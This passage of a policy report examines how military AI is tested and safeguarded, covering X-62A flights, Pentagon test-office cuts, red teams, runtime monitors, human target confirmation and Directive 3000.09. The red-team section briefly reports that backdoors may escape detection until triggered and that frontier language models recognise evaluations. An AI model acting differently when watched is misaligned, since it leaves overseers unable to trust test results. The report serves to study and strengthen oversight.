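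AI agents began flying the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues, but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It expected these differences, which are a good reason to test in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, because a separate safety system on the aircraft limited what a bad agent could do.

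The programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Because the software kept changing, the flights were not 21 trials of one system.

In the final month, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been on a collision course, they would have hit each other in just over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. The team had also tested whether the agents obeyed combat training rules, such as keeping a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon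 takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

These flights are strong evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre a fighter at close quarters under supervision, but weaker evidence about who would win. The Pentagon did not disclose the winner. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations.

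In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The target was a T-38, a training jet, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Even if every attempt succeeded and all 27 were independent, the result would show only that the failure rate was below about 10.5 percent. Intercepts on the same flight share the same weather, sensor and target, so eight may be a fairer count of independent trials, and eight successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 percent. The trials demonstrated that the method works, which is a reasonable goal for a research aircraft, but a combat aircraft would need far more trials.

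Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel set of flights tested stronger rules to keep an agent within limits its users had set.

Testing may become easier once no pilot is aboard. Wallin (2025), a fellow at CNAS, notes that the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life than the failure of a crewed one. Testers can let a cheap drone crash on an empty range and learn from it, which they could not do with the crewed X-62A.

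### Gaps in American military testing

The Pentagon's independent test office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its acting head writes in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", so simulation has to cover the rest. Testers then have to validate the simulations by comparing their predictions with real results. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because there were too few resources to do this.

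The chapter on resources, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, lists what the Pentagon still needs for AI:

- **Virtual ranges:** a credible simulated range where testers can run an autonomous system's real software and hardware in realistic conditions.
- **Data specialists:** people who can collect and analyse enough data to measure how well AI-enabled systems perform and how risky they are.
- **Attack specialists:** cyber test teams that understand how AI can help to attack and defend networks.

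These are basic requirements. Without the data specialists, for example, the Pentagon may run thousands of trials and still be unable to work out a failure rate. The office also plans to study what expertise the test workforce has lost in recent cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that those cuts have reached DOT&E itself.

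The annual report's general figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't measure how well AI performs, but they do reveal how often testing falls short:

| Finding in fiscal 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluations in which testing was adequate | 16 of 26 |
| Evaluations in which testing was partly adequate | 6 of 26 |
| Evaluations in which testing was inadequate | 4 of 26 |
| Systems found fully effective, where DOT&E could judge | 4 of 11 |
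| Evaluation reports with too little data for a full assessment | 10 of 28 |

DOT&E rated 4 of 11 systems effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline, because with so few systems, chance alone would produce a result that low about one year in five.

Two of the reasons DOT&E gives for inadequate testing are especially relevant to AI. First, testers sometimes examined a different system from the one troops received. This will happen every time a model is retrained unless testers examine it again. Second, DOT&E often approved test plans on condition that they covered more environments, including the Arctic and the tropics. Models trained on Middle Eastern video are likely to do worst in such places.

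The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the same study for the Air Force, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and had relied on methods improvised for each project. Testers also often did not know what to test against, because it is hard to write requirements for a model whose behaviour changes with new data. A requirement to detect 90 percent of tanks, for example, is of little use unless it specifies the terrain, the weather and how many false alarms are acceptable.

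Its main recommendation was to put one senior official in charge of AI testing, since nobody below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs had authority to make the necessary changes. It also urged the Air Force to test throughout a system's life, train or recruit AI testers, and treat data as a "first-class citizen", with its own budget and collection plans. Without someone in charge, each project is likely to go on inventing its own methods, though one official cannot supply the missing test data or skilled staff.

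The Pentagon has since filled part of the gap in guidance. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing by developers, and DOT&E planned a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In a document on its reform plan, DOT&E also accepted the case for testing throughout a system's life, writing that the complexity of AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". GAO wants Pentagon policy to go further and require repeated testing with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing and partly agreed with five.

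### The lesson from self-driving cars

The strongest evidence that simulation misses important faults comes from roads. Self-driving cars use similar vision models, and American law requires companies to report their crashes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts Californian crashes from 2023 into four types:

| What happened | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
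|---|---|---|
| The car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% | No |
| The car handled someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| The car missed a real object | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw the scene correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

By this count, 83 percent of the crashes were of types that appeared only on the road. In one of them, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car. The car braked but struck her too. It had no sensor for objects underneath it, so it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Developers could have simulated this accident only if somebody had imagined it.

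The 50 percent figure is less convincing as evidence of imaginary obstacles. Cummings notes that about 30 percent of human drivers' crashes are also hits from behind. If a car avoided half of the other crashes, that share would rise from 30 to 46 percent even if the car never braked without a reason. Even without this figure, the pedestrian case and others like it would be enough to support the broader argument that driving on real roads exposes faults designers overlooked.

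Cummings concludes that no AI system that learns from data can mature in simulation alone, and that governments should build physical test ranges and share the cost with companies and allies. They should also share what they learn, as airlines did in the 1990s by exchanging accident reports to solve problems with cockpit automation.

An army can't rehearse a war on the scale of ordinary traffic. A fleet of 500 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, collects 5,000 hours of experience every day. An army that flew 100 drones for two hours a day in a ten-day exercise would collect 2,000 hours, and might then wait a year for the next exercise. An enemy will also study a weapon to find ways to make it fail, which other drivers don't do to a car. The army has to guess what its enemy will do, and it may not want to practise its best methods where foreign satellites can watch. DOT&E gives security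 as one reason for moving some tests into simulators.

Simulation can cover far more situations than live testing, but that doesn't justify relying on it, because a few live tests can expose a bad simulator. Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone will fail in 1 percent of attacks, and the drone fails in three of 20 live ones. If the prediction were right, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20 attacks, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong. Twenty successes would be much less conclusive, because they are consistent with any failure rate up to about 14 percent. A sensible programme would therefore use simulation to search thousands of situations for likely trouble, and use its few live tests on the situations where a mistake in the simulator would matter most.

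The comparison is also limited because self-driving cars get human help that a drone cannot get once it has lost its radio link. According to Cummings, all self-driving companies use remote staff who help cars interpret difficult scenes or take over the driving. The cars' safety record therefore partly reflects the work of these staff.

### Testing people and machine together

Testers can't tell from a model's error rate alone how many errors will lead to a strike, because that also depends on the people who check its output. The National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI work together. They recommended that developers choose such measures during design, including measures of users' trust, and keep measuring after the system enters service. The X-62A programme measured how far pilots trusted the AI to handle a dogfight.

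DOT&E wants testers to study operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do this. Surveys are a sensible way to find out whether a screen is confusing or a shift is too long, but a poor way to measure how many mistakes people catch, because a reviewer who misses a false target doesn't know it and can't report it.

Planting known false targets in the normal queue would measure this directly, and it would be feasible for a headquarters. The test needs about 40 false targets at each pace to have a good chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 80 percent at 36 minutes per target from one of 50 percent at 7 minutes. If 5 percent of the cases in the queue are false targets, that means 800 cases at each pace, which would take 480 hours at the slower pace and 93 at the faster. A staff of 20 could finish both sets in about 29 hours per person, or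 less than three 12-hour shifts.

A realistic test has to be as monotonous as a real queue, where nearly every target is correct. Making half the cases wrong would save time, because testers would need only 80 cases at each pace, but reviewers who caught 80 percent of the errors in such a test might catch far fewer in a real queue.

### Tests by hostile teams

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force set up such a team for AI and then test its systems against the attacks the team finds.

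Red teams are necessary because the calculations above assume that failures occur at random, whereas an enemy causes them deliberately. If a model fails on one image in a million, it will almost certainly pass 3,000 random trials. An opponent who finds that image and paints it on every truck can make the model fail every time, so the failure rate in random testing sets no limit on the failure rate under attack.

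A red team's success is much more informative than its failure. A team that defeats a model in an afternoon has found a serious weakness, but a team that finds nothing may have missed one that others could find with more time, more skill or a copy of the model. To be useful, a result must therefore include how long the team tried and what it had access to. DOT&E found that some networks and subsystems had been off limits in cyber tests, although an enemy would not respect such limits.

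The National Academies also found reasons to doubt much of the existing research. Most published attacks assume free access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the Air Force protects it properly. Researchers also usually test on standard image collections that are too unlike real operations. Defences work against known attacks but not new ones, and making a model harder to fool often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. The assumption of free access is more realistic for drones, because an enemy can capture them, so a red team should have a full copy of the model when it attacks them.

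Even a good red team can miss some faults. The National Academies concluded that the best current tests may be unable to detect a backdoor until its trigger appears. Frontier language models can also recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that one of Anthropic's models correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time in testing by the British government's AI Security Institute.

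## Safeguards in use and who enforces them

Even a well-tested AI system will enter service with faults that nobody has found. Seven safeguards can limit the damage, and each suits a particular kind of failure:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | A weapon meets vehicles or people its users never considered | The approved target is itself a mistake |
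| Human confirmation | The AI proposes a wrong target | Reviewers lack the time, information or authority to refuse |
| Runtime monitor | A complex program goes beyond set limits | The error breaks no limit that a simple program can check |
| Age limit on data | The target has moved or changed its use | Somebody renews the record without looking at the site |
| Return to an earlier model version | An update makes the model worse | Nobody notices, or other software no longer works with the old version |
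| Drills without the AI | Staff lose the skills to replace it | The drill is rare, easy or announced in advance |
| Incident reporting | The same mistake happens again elsewhere | Units hide mistakes or never discover them |

### Limits and runtime monitors

Limits on a weapon's use, such as the area it may search, reduce the number of mistakes it can make even if its model doesn't improve. Suppose a drone wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless vehicles as targets, and an area has two such vehicles per square kilometre. If the drone may search 100 square kilometres, it will wrongly flag about 10 vehicles. If it may search only four square kilometres, it will probably flag none.

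Limiting a weapon to a small area lets a commander check the area for civilians beforehand, but the result soon goes out of date because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross an area two kilometres wide in less than two and a half minutes. Limits on target type are weaker still, because the weapon relies on its own model to recognise the type. No limit of this kind would have protected the school in Minab, where the missile apparently went where its users had sent it.

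In Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area their users intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get more input from its operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it has to stop. The rule therefore restricts forces most under heavy jamming, when they most want autonomy.

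A runtime monitor is a simpler, checkable program that watches a complex one and overrides it at set limits. For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, it repeats four steps:

1. It reads the drone's position, speed and direction.
2. It predicts how far the drone could get before the next check.
3. It compares that prediction with the boundary, leaving enough room to turn.
4. If there is too little room, it hands control to a simple backup program that turns the drone around.

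Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres a second, the monitor checks once a second, a turn takes 45 metres, and the position reading could be wrong by 20 metres. The monitor must then intervene 95 metres from the boundary (30 + 45 + 20). Engineers can check this distance without understanding the AI that flies the drone. The separate safety system on the X-62A test aircraft did a similar job.

A monitor can only enforce rules about things it can measure. If an enemy's false GPS signals shift a drone's apparent position by 500 metres, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. It also can't distinguish a missile launcher from a bus without another recognition model, which would have weaknesses of its own. It can still block a shot when two sensors disagree or when the positions of friendly troops are out of date.

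### When confirmation becomes a formality

Human confirmation is supposed to catch the errors that a monitor cannot. It works only if operators can realistically refuse, and small details of procedure can prevent that. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation to a superior, tired staff will approve doubtful targets. If silence counts as approval, as in Patriot's automatic mode, a distracted operator approves the shot by doing nothing.

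A headquarters can use its own records to check whether confirming targets has become a formality. Suppose independent checks show that 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers reject three out of 1,000. The reviewers then caught at most three of about 50 mistakes. A high rejection rate is less informative, since reviewers may be rejecting good targets.

One remedy is to cap the number of targets. If 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts and each target takes 20 minutes, they can properly review 720 a day, and any others should wait. Commanders are likely to resist this safeguard more than any other because it gives up the speed they bought the software for.

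A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. Making people responsible gives them a reason to check, but not the time or better information. It can also shift blame to someone who had little chance of catching the mistake, as Hawley thought the Army did to the Patriot officer after the F/A-18 shootdown.

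### Old data, bad updates and lost skills

The age limit on data should depend on the type of target. Strikes on a moving truck require live tracking, while a new image once a year may be enough for a building. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a target list are put to a new use each year. Among 1,000 buildings with seven-year-old images, about 68 will have changed, compared with 10 if the images are a year old. The limit should count from the date of the latest image rather than the latest review, because the Minab record went through several reviews without anyone correcting it.

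Restoring an earlier version is the quickest remedy for a bad update, provided the force has kept the old model and everything needed to run it. But staff first have to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong labels from 5 to 8 percent, and analysts check 100 random labels a day against independent evidence. They will need about four days of checks to have a good chance of telling the change from random variation. If the model labels 5,000 objects a day, it will have made about 600 extra mistakes by then. Restoring an old version also won't help against camouflage that appeared after its training, or when the government has banned its supplier.

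Drills without the AI keep the fallback working and show how good it is. American policy may discourage them. In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that orders a budget review of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise in which the AI fails halfway through could still count as incorporating it, but a commander who planned a whole exercise without AI would risk losing funding.

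Incident reporting helps only if a useful warning reaches other users in time, which did not happen before the Dhahran attack. Reports should include near misses, because serious accidents are too rare to provide enough lessons on their own. They should also state how often each system was used, since ten incidents in 100 uses are far more alarming than ten in 100,000. Targeting software's most serious mistakes may never be recorded unless somebody investigates on the ground.

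### Reviews under Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's strictest check on autonomous weapons is a senior review, which most of them must pass twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review.

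An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to learned models, because a small round of retraining may change a model's behaviour a great deal, and officials have to decide whether a change is substantial before they know its effects.

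Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by targeting equipment such as incoming missiles. The second exemption is reasonable because these systems often have only seconds to react. But Patriot was doing this kind of job when it shot down two friendly aircraft, so the exemption covers a use known to be dangerous. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

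It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. No part of the department had triggered the full process when Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, spoke to reporters before the 2023 revision, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the revision, officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. If the review has gone unused, the rules may have deterred risky proposals, or developers may have designed their weapons to qualify for an exemption. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

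The presidential order to revise the directive also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out that this puts the directive on a fixed review schedule for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough for the first revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases and airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

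### The GAO audit

GAO's October 2026 audit is the best public evidence of whether the Pentagon applies its own AI rules. A 2021 memo set out six principles for "Responsible AI", which include oversight, testing and monitoring in service, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. GAO surveyed officials in charge of 10 AI projects, including ones that identify targets and process surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

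| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI principles | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The third answer matters most for safety in use. If the official in charge does not know who will monitor a system, its users can hardly count on someone noticing when its performance gets worse.

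The sample is too small to describe the whole Pentagon. Even if GAO had drawn the 10 projects at random from all 378, finding four would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memo was not a formal instruction. That helps explain the results, but it is also a problem, because a project that ignores the memo may not be breaking any binding rule.

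The division that supports this work was authorised to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and deal with the staffing problem, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

Its parent, the chief AI office, has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. The January strategy put the same under secretary in charge of removing barriers to AI. One official can weigh speed against safety more quickly than two, but a safety specialist who wants to delay a project now has to persuade the official in charge of speeding it up.

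### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, which would save about $300 million a year. He argued that the office did redundant work that kept weapons from reaching troops, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

The loss of contractors may matter more than the loss of staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Greg Zacharias, former chief scientist of the Pentagon's testing office, put the total reduction at 80 percent and predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail". Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it burdensome and thought reducing its scope "might make some sense".

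A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. If all 46 remaining staff supervised programmes, each would have almost four, compared with fewer than two before. The officers who assess weapons said they had been given more programmes, ones outside their expertise, or both. They also feared that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

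These officers have an interest in defending their office, and GAO's published summary identifies no weapon that failed because of the cuts. But their warning is plausible, and such a failure would be hard to find because the staff who would have documented it are gone. The cuts also weaken safeguards after weapons are fielded, because Directive 3000.09 relies on DOT&E to set standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons in service and to help decide when changes call for new tests. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

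### The policy of speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

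The board's limits matter because many safeguards are policy rather than law. Congress requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major weapon programmes, so the board cannot waive that approval. The senior reviews required by Directive 3000.09 are Pentagon policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive them, although no public evidence shows that it has.

There are serious reasons to field weapons and updates faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in a similar group in 2019. Both sides in Ukraine adapt within months, so a force that takes years to approve an update will send troops into battle with equipment the enemy has already learned to defeat. Steckler writes that a major war would remove many barriers to AI but might leave too little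 time to build weapons and retrain forces.

Delaying a weapon for more testing is justified if the testing can be expected to save more lives than the delay loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and an undiscovered fault in it would kill 60. Testing for six more months would lose 12 lives, so it would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 20 percent chance of finding and fixing such a fault. Testing for one more week would lose about half a life on average, so a 1 percent chance would justify it.

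This is a good argument against very long tests of defensive equipment, but not against short tests of anything. It is weaker for targeting software, which has not been proven to save lives or win battles and whose mistakes can kill many civilians at once. The 30-day rule applies equally to a model that drafts supply reports and one that helps rank targets.

Testing may not be the main cause of delay. GAO calls it the "canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals problems that began with unrealistic plans. Cutting tests would leave troops to discover those problems.

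The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, combines a push for speed with stronger language on safety. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", where learned models are weakest. It also orders officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

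The memorandum addresses dependence on suppliers by requiring contracts to ensure that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless the agencies grant a waiver of up to a year. Forces could therefore still lose a model suddenly because of a decision by their own government.

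### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of many barriers to adopting AI was long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They also expect haste to backfire, because operators will learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody knows how it fails. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by building trust.

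Kane and Chaudhry are less fair to the June memorandum. They say it requires new models within a month, but that rule comes from the January strategy. They also say it names no office responsible for assurance, although it assigns the testing methods to the defence secretary, working through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Their underlying complaint is sounder, because the memorandum puts no single office in charge and provides no new money.

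Nguyen and Horowitz (2026), in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more favourable to the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, but warns that the value of a standard depends on the means to verify it. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and his main doubt is whether this administration will carry out the memorandum.

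The January strategy gives some support to that doubt. It requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, use and effect on the mission, and makes future funding depend mainly on the last two. It does not require a measure of wrong targets or missed errors. A programme manager who followed these incentives would have little reason to cap the number of targets or run a drill without the AI. Maven illustrates the danger of adding safeguards late, since Palantir added its new checks only after the Minab strike.

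Congress could protect some safeguards by putting them into law, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. According to Liang, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would do the following:

- **Reviews:** make the existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement.
- **Control:** require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
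- **Records:** preserve the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- **Incidents:** create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Skills:** have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills that troops need in war.

The committee's draft is a compromise that largely supports wider military use of AI. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither would make human confirmation meaningful by itself, because a law can require "appropriate levels of human judgment" without giving reviewers more time.

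### British and Chinese approaches

Britain also wants to adopt military AI quickly, but the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) calls it "equally important" to assure staff, Parliament and the public that adoption is safe. The directive covers AI throughout its life and rests on five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to the ministry's development and use of AI, not only to weapons.

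Britain's Ministry of Defence relies largely on named individuals for enforcement. Each of its major organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This makes it clearer who is accountable for a system than in the American arrangement, where some project officials did not know whether monitoring would take place. But the British officers work inside the organisations they oversee, and the account of their progress comes from the ministry. No independent audit comparable to GAO's appears to be public, so although the British rules seem better as written, there is no clear evidence that they work better.

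British defence procurement may also lag behind the rules. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that recent reforms have made procurement faster but not necessarily suited to AI, and recommends developing a market of trusted companies that can check AI products. These companies could add scarce expertise, as long as they did not rely on business from the suppliers they were checking.

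Chinese specialists have published doubts about military AI much like those of Western critics. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The specialists worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that officers could not understand well enough to trust. These are experts' opinions rather than official policy, and they do not show how China tests its weapons. But they weaken the argument that safeguards put only Western forces at a disadvantage, because an army that cannot trust its AI has its own reasons to slow down.

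Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but the talks have not produced a binding treaty.
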